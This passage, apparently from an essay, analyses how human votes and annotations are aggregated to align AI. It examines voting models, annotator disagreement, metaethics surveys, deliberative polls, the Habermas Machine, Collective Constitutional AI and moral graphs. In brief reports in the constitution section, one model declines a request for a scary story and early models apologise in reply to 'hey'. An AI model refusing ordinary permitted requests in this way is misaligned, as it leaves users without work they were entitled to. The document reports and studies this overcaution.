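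That replacement can change the result. Suppose 60% of voters give outcome A a score 1.5 points above B's, and 40% give B a score 2.5 points above A's. The first group chooses A 93% of the time and the second chooses B 99% of the time, so A gets 56% of the votes. But B's average score is 0.1 points higher, so the summary model picks B. The minority wins because its choices are slightly more consistent, which the model treats as a stronger preference.

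Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. The summary model picked the same winner as a Borda count based on the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. These figures measure how well the summary model represents the individual models, not how often it makes the right moral choice. The individual models were also rough, because each voter had made only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate.

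Noothigattu and colleagues present the system as a way to automate decisions when nobody has been able to specify the true ethical principles. It doesn't explicitly assume a correct outcome. It uses maximum likelihood to estimate each voter's values, and it treats her random errors as departures from those values. The collective decision is then a compromise between voters.

However, part of their defence relies on the judgement reading. They admit that some participants may have been poorly informed or careless, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when they combine the models. They also cite a suggestion by Conitzer and others that a combined system could be morally better than any individual, because individual moral mistakes would cancel out. This assumes that moral questions have correct answers and that people don't share the same mistakes.

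The system was a proof of concept, and researchers soon modified it. Richard Kim and colleagues improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, including some of the original team, applied the approach to food donations in Pittsburgh. Their voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticizes how data first collected to describe people's preferences came to be used to make decisions, and then to test whether machines behave ethically.

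Reward models for chatbots usually omit the separate model of each voter, and with it the information needed to study how voters differ.

### Do annotators disagree at random?

Some developers have begun to publish individual annotators' scores. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training chatbots, first included only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on annotators' disagreement, recommends this practice because the sources of disagreement still need study.

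One way to look for structure in disagreement is to group annotators and see whether they disagree less within groups. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) did this with DICES, a dataset in which people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Grouping the raters by gender alone made little difference, but grouping them by a combination of gender, ethnicity, age, locality and education reduced disagreement substantially more.

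Lower disagreement within finer groups suggests that people with similar backgrounds tend to depart from the majority together. But finer groups are also smaller, and smaller groups disagree less by chance. If many people answer by tossing coins, they split almost evenly, but two of them picked at random will agree half the time. The drop in disagreement is therefore evidence of shared values only if it is larger than random groups of the same size would produce.

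Another way to measure disagreement is to check whether groups have opposite preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates how often two groups of users on LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, favoured opposite sides of the same comparison, and reports substantial differences. It also studies votes from another leaderboard, HUMAINE, grouped by voters' ethnicity and political affiliation.

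Chance can produce apparent opposition here too. HUMAINE had 2,998 votes from Republicans and 3,740 from Democrats on 15 chatbots, or about 29 Republican and 36 Democratic votes for each of the 105 possible pairs. If 55% of each party really preferred the same chatbot in a pair, the two samples would still favour different chatbots about 40% of the time. Opposition would be strong evidence of opposed values only if it persisted between the same groups in new votes.

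Some answers may not express any settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They argue that annotators, too, sometimes answer without an opinion or make one up on the spot. In tests on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

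Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. If inconsistent annotators had answered at random, removing them from a large panel would have made majorities clearer but seldom reversed them. This disagreement fits neither the independent errors that the jury theorem assumes nor a split between stable groups with different values. Filtering out inconsistent annotators is also risky, because it changes whose views count if inconsistency is more common among some kinds of people.

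### Different values or a shared bias

Even stable clusters needn't come from different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Annotators who read the word the same way would answer consistently and form a cluster, although all the annotators might agree once someone explained the question. Working conditions can also produce disagreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and found that some disagreement reflected real ambiguity in the language, but some came from annotators labelling without much thought or working at different times.

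Shared bias is harder to rule out. Suppose 60 voters usually answer Yes to a series of questions about euthanasia and 40 usually answer No, and each voter follows her own group's answer 90% of the time. One statistician says that the groups have different values and that everyone is 90% accurate by her own group's standard. Another says that Yes is always correct and that a shared prejudice makes the second group right only 10% of the time. A third says that No is always correct and that the first group has the prejudice. The three models assign the same probability to any given set of ballots, so no number of ballots could provide evidence for one over another. The same problem arises when whole parliaments disagree.

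In the Moral Machine experiment, participants from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of high social status. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both the preferences and the inequality. A conventionalist could treat the pattern as a difference in norms, while a realist who thinks all lives count equally would call it a bias people absorb from their surroundings. The votes are consistent with both interpretations.

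## What surveys and discussion experiments show

Researchers can ask voters whether they were reporting beliefs or stating wishes, which ballots alone don't show. The answers could test Mulligan's claim that the parties to most political disputes implicitly believe in an objective standard. If he is right, voters at least see their votes as judgements.

Mulligan relies mainly on examples. In one, a new country has to make what looks like a purely conventional choice, which side of the road to drive on. There is some evidence that driving on the left causes fewer accidents, and people who still want to drive on the right will have to give reasons, such as convenience for tourists. Mulligan thinks that once they give reasons, they are treating the question as having a correct answer. For abortion, he imagines that God reveals the true principles of morality and that these condemn it. He doesn't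 see how we could excuse someone who knew this and still campaigned to permit abortion.

Neither example is conclusive. The friends choosing a restaurant could also give reasons, such as price or distance. The abortion example suggests that people would defer to a moral standard if they knew of one, but doesn't show that they think one exists.

### Asking whether there is a correct answer

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked Princeton students about 26 statements on facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. In the first experiment, 50 students said whether each statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". In the second, 76 students said whether there could "be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true". Their answers depended heavily on the issue.

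| Subject of the statement | Called it true or false | Said there can be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam | 58% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity | 36% | 51% |
| Stem cell research | 6% | 24% |
| Abortion | 8% | 22% |
| Assisted death | 10% | 17% |

Goodwin and Darley then told each student that somebody else disagreed with her about two of the ethical statements. They called a response fully objective if the student thought that there was a correct answer and that the other person was surely mistaken. Half of the responses were fully objective in the first experiment, which used the true-or-false question, and 70% were in the second.

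These figures support Mulligan less than they seem to, because the researchers had picked statements that each student felt strongly about. The students felt much more strongly about robbery than about abortion, so the 70% is a poor guide to what voters think in a referendum on abortion. The table is a better guide, and it suggests that people are least likely to see a correct answer on the questions that divide them. Only nine of the 76 students gave the same reply for all eight ethical statements. Pölzler argues that the early studies in this field, properly interpreted, show that most people are realists about some moral issues and not about others.

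The phrase "correct answer" is also ambiguous. On average, 64% of students said a statement about a social convention could have a correct answer, compared with 53% for an ethical statement. The figure was above 80% for two statements about traffic rules. The students presumably meant that American law and custom settle which side of the road to drive on, not that the answer would be the same if everyone had agreed to drive on the other side.

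### Offering more answers

To remove this ambiguity, Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, gave people more answers to choose from. They recruited 98 workers through Amazon's online task marketplace and 74 students from the College of Charleston, and kept the 117 who paid attention and understood the instructions. In one of the questions about morality in general, participants chose whether it was most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or an exclamation such as "Yeah!"

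Other questions described two people from the same culture who disagreed about a particular moral sentence. Participants could say that only one was right, both were right, both were wrong, or neither was right or wrong. Those who said that only one was right then considered the same disagreement between people from cultures with opposite views. If they now said that both were right, Pölzler and Wright counted them as cultural relativists, whose view is close to conventionalism.

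By this measure, very few participants were realists. They gave anti-realist answers 77% of the time about morality in general and 89% of the time about particular issues. Realist answers were most common, at 28%, on the question of whether men who violently punish their children are cruel. They made up 14% of answers on abortion, 9% on the death penalty and 2% on racial discrimination in hiring. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none was consistently realist.

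Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how they classify cultural relativists. The older method counts people as realists if they say that when two people from the same culture disagree, only one is right. When Pölzler and Wright rescored their data this way, the share of realist answers on particular issues rose from 11% to 40%.

The 40% figure is more relevant to voting, because a community's norms can provide the correct outcome that the judgement reading requires. A cultural relativist can therefore think that her neighbour is mistaken about euthanasia and that a national referendum is evidence of which of them is right. But the most common answer on particular issues, at 42%, was that both people were right because each person's own beliefs determine what is true for her. Someone who thinks this about euthanasia thinks a Yes ballot and a No ballot can both be correct. So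 even on the scoring most favourable to Mulligan, most answers conflicted with his view.

Most of the study's questions offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, so careless participants would have looked like anti-realists. On one question with six answers, choosing at random would have produced 67% anti-realist responses, and the actual figure was 68%. The participants weren't choosing at random, since 30% picked one anti-realist answer and only 4% picked another, but this question is weak evidence that they leaned towards anti-realism. The comparison of morality with science, taste and so on is better evidence, because it had the same balance of answers and 79% chose an anti-realist one. Pölzler and Wright also report that the disagreement questions gave sensible results in a separate study, where people mostly gave realist answers about science and anti-realist answers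 about taste.

Mulligan could reply that a questionnaire is the wrong test, because he says that people believe in an objective standard "implicitly". The philosopher David Brink, whom Pölzler and Wright quote, makes a similar reply in defence of realism, saying that he is interested in what moral thought and practice presuppose and isn't predicting the result of a Gallup poll. A voter might tick "both people are right" on a form and still tell her brother that he is wrong about abortion. Pölzler and Wright answer that their results hardly changed when they removed the philosophical explanations from the disagreement questions. This weakens the objection, but judging a disagreement between two strangers is still quite different from taking part in one.

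People may also choose these answers to make a good impression. In one study from *Signaling (in)tolerance (2024)*, participants gave different answers depending on whether they were trying to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. In another, telling participants that either kind of person would evaluate them had no effect. The researchers couldn't tell whether participants didn't care about the evaluation or reputation matters less than expected. If reputation does matter, some people who say both sides are right are being polite.

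### What voters believe about their own votes

These surveys can show what voters think they are doing. Some philosophers have also wanted to use them as evidence about whether morality is objective. According to Pölzler, the "presumptive argument" is that if people believe morality is objective, we have some reason to think it is. Pölzler and Wright think their results mean that any such presumption favours anti-realism.

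Neither version does much to settle whether a vote has a correct outcome. Two astrologers who disagree about what a comet foretells both believe there is a correct answer, even though comets foretell nothing. A voter who thinks morality is a matter of taste could also be wrong, and her ballot might then still correlate with a moral fact she doesn't believe in.

The surveys are more useful for choosing a noise model. If only about a fifth of voters think that a question about abortion has a correct answer, as in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, it is hard to treat all the ballots as attempts to find it. Using only the ballots of people who do see a correct answer would give religious voters extra influence over the estimate. In Pölzler and Wright's data, participants who were more religious gave more realist answers, mainly because they thought moral facts depend on God's will. Nothing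 in the surveys shows that religious voters are more often right.

### Discussion without agreement

Voters who start with little sense of a correct answer might still move towards one by talking. If people who disagree hear the same arguments and end up closer together, they may have moved closer to the truth, but their convergence alone doesn't show that.

Deliberative polls provide some of the best data on how discussion affects people's views. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same interview questions again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine of these polls, in which between 132 and 343 people ranked options on a total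 of 13 issues.

They were looking for single-peaked rankings, like those of Adler's five advisors. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line so that each person ranks options lower the further they are from their favorite in either direction. Majority cycles can't occur if everyone's ranking fits the same line, and they are less likely if only some people's do. In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) attribute the appeal of this goal to critics' objection that full consensus demands too much and threatens pluralism.

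List and colleagues describe how discussion might lead people to arrange options along the same line. People discussing energy might realise that the choice is largely between low cost and a clean environment. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment will now tend to rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost will tend to do the reverse. They still disagree about which option is best, but both place gas between coal and wind.

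List and colleagues measured this by the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same line. Across the 13 issues, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was in New Haven, on whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

Agreement about which option was best usually fell, rising on only four of the 13 issues. In one poll for a Texas electricity company, 69% of those who named a first choice initially wanted new wind or solar plants. After the weekend, 51% wanted energy conservation and 29% wanted wind or solar. The share of rankings that fitted one line rose from 41% to 56%, while support spread out over more options. The leading option could have changed because people learned about costs and benefits, without any change in their values.

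Three of the Texas polls also asked people to rank goals, such as keeping costs low, protecting the environment and meeting everyone's basic needs. These rankings are closer to judgements about values. Here too, the share of rankings that fitted one line rose after discussion, by 9 to 14 points, but agreement on the most important goal rose in only one of the three polls.

There was no average gain on the three issues that had already received the most public attention: the British monarchy, the Australian head of state and New Haven's airport. A referendum on abortion or euthanasia would probably be more like these than like a question about property-tax revenue.

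Placing the options along a shared line can make a majority decision more coherent, but it doesn't identify the correct option. The five-ballot profile is single-peaked, yet plausible noise models still give different winners for it. The majority's choice on such a line is the middle voter's favourite, and List and colleagues recommend it as an attractive compromise, which is a reason someone with the preference reading can accept.

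### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tried to produce agreement directly in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system from Chinchilla, an early Google DeepMind language model, and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Their experiments included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

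In a typical session, about five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several statements that the group might endorse and predicted how each member would rank them. It chose which statements to show by applying a voting rule to these predicted rankings, using a rule that near-copies of a statement couldn't skew. The participants then ranked the statements they saw and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used these criticisms to draft revised statements, which the group then ranked.

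Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups totaling 439 people. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

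In three more sets of groups, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might just like whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another test with 245 participants. They ranked revised statements that drew on their criticisms above those that didn't.

Because people can endorse a statement without changing their minds, Tessler and colleagues also asked for participants' positions before and after each session. They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Positions converged after discussion through the system, but not when participants only exchanged opinions with one another. Support for the majority position also grew. The researchers replicated these results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample.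 Groups in the assembly tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues, and the researchers found that bias in the system didn't explain this.

Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation.

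Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise approval, which a statement can win by identifying a correct answer, but also by splitting the difference or leaving out whatever divides the group. Their index of agreement also doesn't measure correctness. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points. If one person in the minority changes sides, the score rises to 60, whichever side was right.

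### Why a group might converge

Suppose five people vote independently on a bill, and each has a 60% chance of being right. They split three to two in favour. If the bill was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, there is now a 60% chance that it is right. They then discuss it and vote again, and all five support it. If these were five independent judgements, the chance would be 88%. But if the two dissenters merely joined the majority, the second vote adds no evidence and the chance is still 60%. How much the second vote should raise our confidence therefore depends on why the dissenters changed their minds.

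Conformity is one possible explanation for convergence. The Habermas Machine results are some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since people who saw one another's opinions without mediation didn't converge. Participants also wrote and ranked in private. But a polished statement presented as the group's common ground might put more pressure on a dissenter than four separate opinions do.

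Different groups moved in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence against conformity than it seems. Suppose 60% of a population supports a bill, and we divide people at random into groups of five. About 68% of the groups will start with a majority in favour. If every dissenter then joins her group's majority, overall support will rise from 60% to 68% and most groups will move towards Yes, even though nobody has heard a good argument. The groups that started with a majority against the bill would be a better test. They should move further towards No if their members are conforming, but towards Yes if the discussion gave people good reasons to support the bill.

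A second explanation is that people compromise: they may accept a joint statement because the group needs one, without changing their own views. This is probably not the full explanation, because people's positions also changed between the private surveys taken before and after the sessions.

It is harder to rule out that discussion corrects factual errors. In the deliberative polls with suitable questions, participants' scores on factual questions rose by about 22 percentage points. Single-peaked rankings also increased more among people who knew more at the end, by 15 points compared with 5 for the others. List and colleagues take this as evidence that participants did more than copy the rankings of politicians they liked. It also suggests that at least part of the improvement was in knowledge of the facts. If voters who oppose euthanasia only because they expect abuse learn that the safeguards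 work, they will come to agree with its supporters, but that agreement will not be evidence about whose values are correct.

List and colleagues cite an experiment within the New Haven poll that comes closest to isolating the effect of discussion. Half of the participants discussed the airport before tax revenue, and the other half did the reverse. For tax revenue, most or all of the increase in single-peaked rankings in each half came during the session on that topic. This shows that the sessions caused the change, rather than the briefing materials or conversations at home. But each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of argument from that of information or social pressure.

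A better experiment would randomly assign people to read the facts alone, see only how others had voted, exchange arguments, or exchange arguments under a requirement to agree on a joint statement. The organisers would form some groups with a Yes majority and others with a No majority, and would ask everyone again in private several months later. If discussion moves people towards Yes on average, the explanations make different predictions.

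| Explanation | Groups that start with a No majority | Private views months later | People who only read the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Move towards No | Drift back | Change little |
| Compromise | Sign a middle position | Same as before the discussion | Change little |
| Correction of factual errors | Move towards Yes | Stay changed | Move towards Yes about as much |
| Persuasion about values | Move towards Yes | Stay changed | Move towards Yes less, or not at all |

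The organisers should also ask conditional questions, such as whether the law should permit euthanasia if the safeguards work. If people's answers to these change while their factual beliefs stay the same, the discussion has probably changed their values.

Persuasion about values could still lead people away from the truth. A skilful speaker can spread a prejudice, and people who share one may find the same bad argument convincing. The participants' confidence wouldn't show whether this had happened. Beebe reports Goodwin and Darley's finding that people rate a moral claim as more objective when they think more people agree with it. So participants who have just seen their group converge are likely to feel surer that they have found a correct answer, even if they converged through conformity.

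Repeating the experiment in countries with different norms would reduce the risk that a shared local prejudice explains the result. If groups in countries that permit euthanasia and in countries that forbid it all moved towards the same answer, a conventionalist would struggle to explain why. A constructivist who thinks moral truth is what people would accept after fair discussion could count the result as direct evidence of that truth. A realist would still need a reason to think that discussion helps people detect moral facts, and an expressivist could say that people simply have similar attitudes once they have heard the same arguments.

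## Turning public statements and votes into an AI constitution

Groups that used the Habermas Machine only had to agree on a statement. When the statement is a rule for a chatbot, a developer can also train the chatbot to follow it. Anthropic does this with Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles called a constitution. A grader model reads a prompt and two possible responses, then picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train the chatbot on many such choices, much as they use annotators' choices in RLHF.

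In 2023 Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, relied on a constitution, or set of principles, that the company's employees had put together, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to produce another one, in partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs "Alignment Assemblies" to bring public input into AI development. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers turned the public's statements into principles and what happened when they trained a model on them.

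### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilot tests without this filter, many people were confused and submitted off-topic statements.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements at the start as examples, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each.

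CIP moderated the statements on its own, using criteria it and Anthropic had chosen in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly written or technically infeasible, which left 275. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution couldn't give the model a way to report crimes. That is a good technical reason, but supporting the statement also meant taking a side in a conflict between privacy and public safety, and removing it took that conflict out of the vote.

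Huang and colleagues ranked the remaining statements by how well two groups of voters agreed on them, using a formula explained below. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar because they didn't know how well their training method would work on a very different one. They acknowledge that there was no "true" cut-off.

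They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* expresses some doubt about the merging, because keeping duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. But it would also have given extra weight to ideas that people repeated only because Polis hadn't shown them the earlier versions. Near-copies of a chatbot's answers cause the same problem for reward models. The public's final constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

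### Agreement across groups

Polis divides participants into groups by how they vote. It first places them on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then uses a clustering algorithm to draw the groups. In this case it found two. The score that the researchers used to rank statements is called group-aware consensus. For a statement s, it is the product, over all groups g, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees:

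GAC(s) = product over g of P(agree | g, s).

Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second agree with statement A, while 55% of each group agree with statement B. Overall, 60% of people agree with A and 55% agree with B. Group-aware consensus multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, which gives 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, for A and 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, for B. It therefore ranks B higher, although fewer people agree with it.

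Huang and colleagues chose this score to help protect against a tyranny of the majority. Group size does not affect it. If the first group had 900 members and the second had 100, 84% of all participants would support the first statement, and it would still lose. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, so every successful statement had the support of at least 72% of each group.

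This is a strange way to count votes if they are noisy reports of one correct answer. If each statement either belongs in the correct constitution or doesn't, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of judging this correctly, then it doesn't matter which group a vote comes from. If 20 people from each group vote, the first statement gets 24 votes for and 16 against, and the second gets 22 for and 18 against. Starting from even odds, we should be 96% sure that the first statement belongs and 84% sure that the second does. Under this model, we would also hardly ever see a gap as wide as 90% support in one group and 30% in the other, so seeing one should make us suspect that the groups really differ.

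We can't justify the rule by assuming that one group is more competent than the other, or that the two groups make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose there are two statements, X and Y, and two batches of voters, each with ten people from group A and ten from group B.

| Voters | Support for X in A and B | Score of X | Support for Y in A and B | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 100% and 30% | 0.30 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 |
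| Second batch | 30% and 100% | 0.30 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 |
| Both together | 65% and 65% | 0.42 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 |

Y wins in each batch, but X wins when we combine them. The rule therefore fails Conitzer and Sandholm's test, as the single transferable vote did. If voters err independently, there is no noise model under which the rule's winner is always the best estimate of the correct statement, even if the model treats the two groups differently.

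The rule is easier to defend as an estimate if members of a group share their errors. In the extreme case, a whole group provides only as much evidence as one voter. Suppose each group's majority is right 60% of the time, independently of the other's. The majorities disagree on the statement with 90% and 30% support, which leaves the odds even. Both majorities favour the statement with 55% support in each group, so it has a 69% chance of being correct. In this case, agreement across groups is better evidence than a large total vote.

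So the rule assumes that the groups differ in either their values or their biases, and we can't tell which from the votes. If the groups have different values, the rule makes sense as a compromise. It resembles Nash's bargaining solution, which picked the policy with the highest product of gains for Ruth's and Omar's groups.

The compromise also depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. Suppose it splits the first group in two, and 90% of each half supports the first statement. That statement now scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.24, while the other scores 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.17. The ranking reverses although nobody changed their vote. Whoever sets up the clustering therefore helps decide whose objections count separately.

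### The public's constitution and the model

Huang and colleagues found that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it encouraged good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

Agreement was high across all 275 statements. The median group-aware consensus was 0.70, the score a statement would get if 84% of each group supported it. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could therefore "transcend partisan divides". Vague wording probably accounts for some of the agreement. The principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* include choosing the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable".

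The researchers had marked eight of their own 21 example statements as potentially controversial. The public's constitution has a principle about conspiracy theories that resembles one of the eight, but nothing that closely matches the other seven. Two of those seven took opposite sides on whether the AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and both failed because the two groups disagreed about them. The constitution therefore doesn't answer that question, and when it comes up in a conversation, the chatbot's answer has to come from somewhere else.

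Principles that passed separately can also conflict, and Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model. Under one principle, the model should choose the "least scary" response, and under another, the most helpful one. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined, whereas the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who voted against scary AI may not have meant to rule out scary fiction.

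To compare the constitutions, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores below come from people who chat with two models at once and pick the response they prefer.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test of knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
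| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Anthropic's constitution did better on harmlessness, the only difference here that might matter. Huang and colleagues call the 22-point gap only just statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means winning about 53% of comparisons.

The model with the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including age, religion and disability. Anthropic describes this difference as "clear but small". The models also handled some controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why it was real, while the other responded that it had no view.

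These results show that ordinary people can supply principles for a working chatbot without making it noticeably less capable. The researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model follows those principles. They also made choices during training that no participant voted on, including how cautious the chatbot should be, which is a question of values. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for harmful behaviour, and the researchers had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness data.

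### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that looking for statements with broad support tends to produce vague ones. Some of their evidence is unfair, because they list "The AI should not give advice" among the values that the public agreed on, although Anthropic reports dropping that statement because too few people supported it. But they also cite "the most good qualities", which did get into the constitution. They add that people's values improve with experience, and that popular or average values leave out what the most thoughtful people have learned.

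Their alternative is a moral graph, which records values and people's judgements about which are wiser. They tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. In another, a parent asked how to deal with a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third was about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6.

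The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the person had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It used the answers to write a "values card", which lists what a person with that value looks for when choosing. One card might have the chatbot look for ways to let the girl decide without pressure, while another might have it look for more experienced people in her life who could advise her.

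Next, participants judged pairs of values. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The first value may clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

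To find the best values for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from values that score highly themselves. Suppose three values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. D has only one arrow pointing to it, but it receives most of A's score. With PageRank's usual settings, D comes first, scoring about 4.0 to A's 3.6. If participants had simply voted for their favourite value, their votes would not have shown that D improves on A.

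This can help a minority with relevant experience. Klingefjord and colleagues treated women who had considered an abortion as experts on the abortion question. As more people took part, a value called "Informed Autonomy", from one of these women, rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by number of votes. We would hope to see this if the others were learning from her. The result is less impressive to someone like Omar, who may think people learn more about the question from other experiences, such as caring for a disabled child.

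Of the participants, 89% felt well represented by the process, 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest, and about 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but they could be just as satisfied with a graph that led them away from the truth.

The arrows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to bias in the model. A simple check would be to write a second story in which the person moves in the opposite direction and show it to different participants. If most of them also said the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the way the stories were written.

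Participants were about as likely to choose cards that came from a different question (38.3% of the time) as cards that came from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues infer that the values generalise to new situations. The result could also mean that the cards are less specific to their contexts than the method requires, if a card written about homework seems just as suitable for a question about abortion.

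### Learning without an answer key

Participants in the moral graph stated what they wanted, but they also judged whether somebody had become wiser, and that judgement can be mistaken. This looks like the judgement reading, except that nobody assumes there is a complete ranking of values for the judgements to recover. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that we can recognise a step as an improvement without a final rule, such as maximising happiness, that justifies every step.

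People can plausibly recognise a single change in their values as an improvement. A parent who used to value obedience may come to see that she really cared about her son's ability to manage his own life, and she can know she has learned something without a complete theory of parenting. But a series of such changes might not lead everyone to the same values. Ruth and Omar could both begin by valuing frank advice. Ruth might then learn to value helping people decide for themselves, and Omar might learn to value connecting people with others who have lived through the same thing. Each could recognise the other's change as a gain and still think their own final value was better.

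A graph with two such endpoints doesn't show which is wiser, but PageRank will usually score one above the other. At most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 values have an arrow between them, so most of the ranking depends on indirect comparisons. These work only if "wiser than" carries over from one step to the next, and Klingefjord and colleagues say this needs more research. About 4% of the time, they found a conflict they couldn't resolve and left the two values unranked, which is the right response for a pluralist.

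Their definition of wisdom also needs some moral standard to work. Someone who joins a cult may learn to choose by loyalty and feel that she no longer needs honesty. To deny that she has become wiser, we have to make the moral judgement that loyalty didn't really clarify what was important about honesty. Beddor made a similar objection to Blackburn, who explained moral error by appealing to improvement. The participants can make this moral judgement for us, but then we are again relying on their competence without known correct answers to check it against.

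### Moral choices that come before the vote

Both methods are appealing partly because they seem to let developers avoid imposing their own values. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this is partly an illusion. Combining many people's views can help, they say, but it "merely relocates" the moral choices, often to places where they are harder to see.

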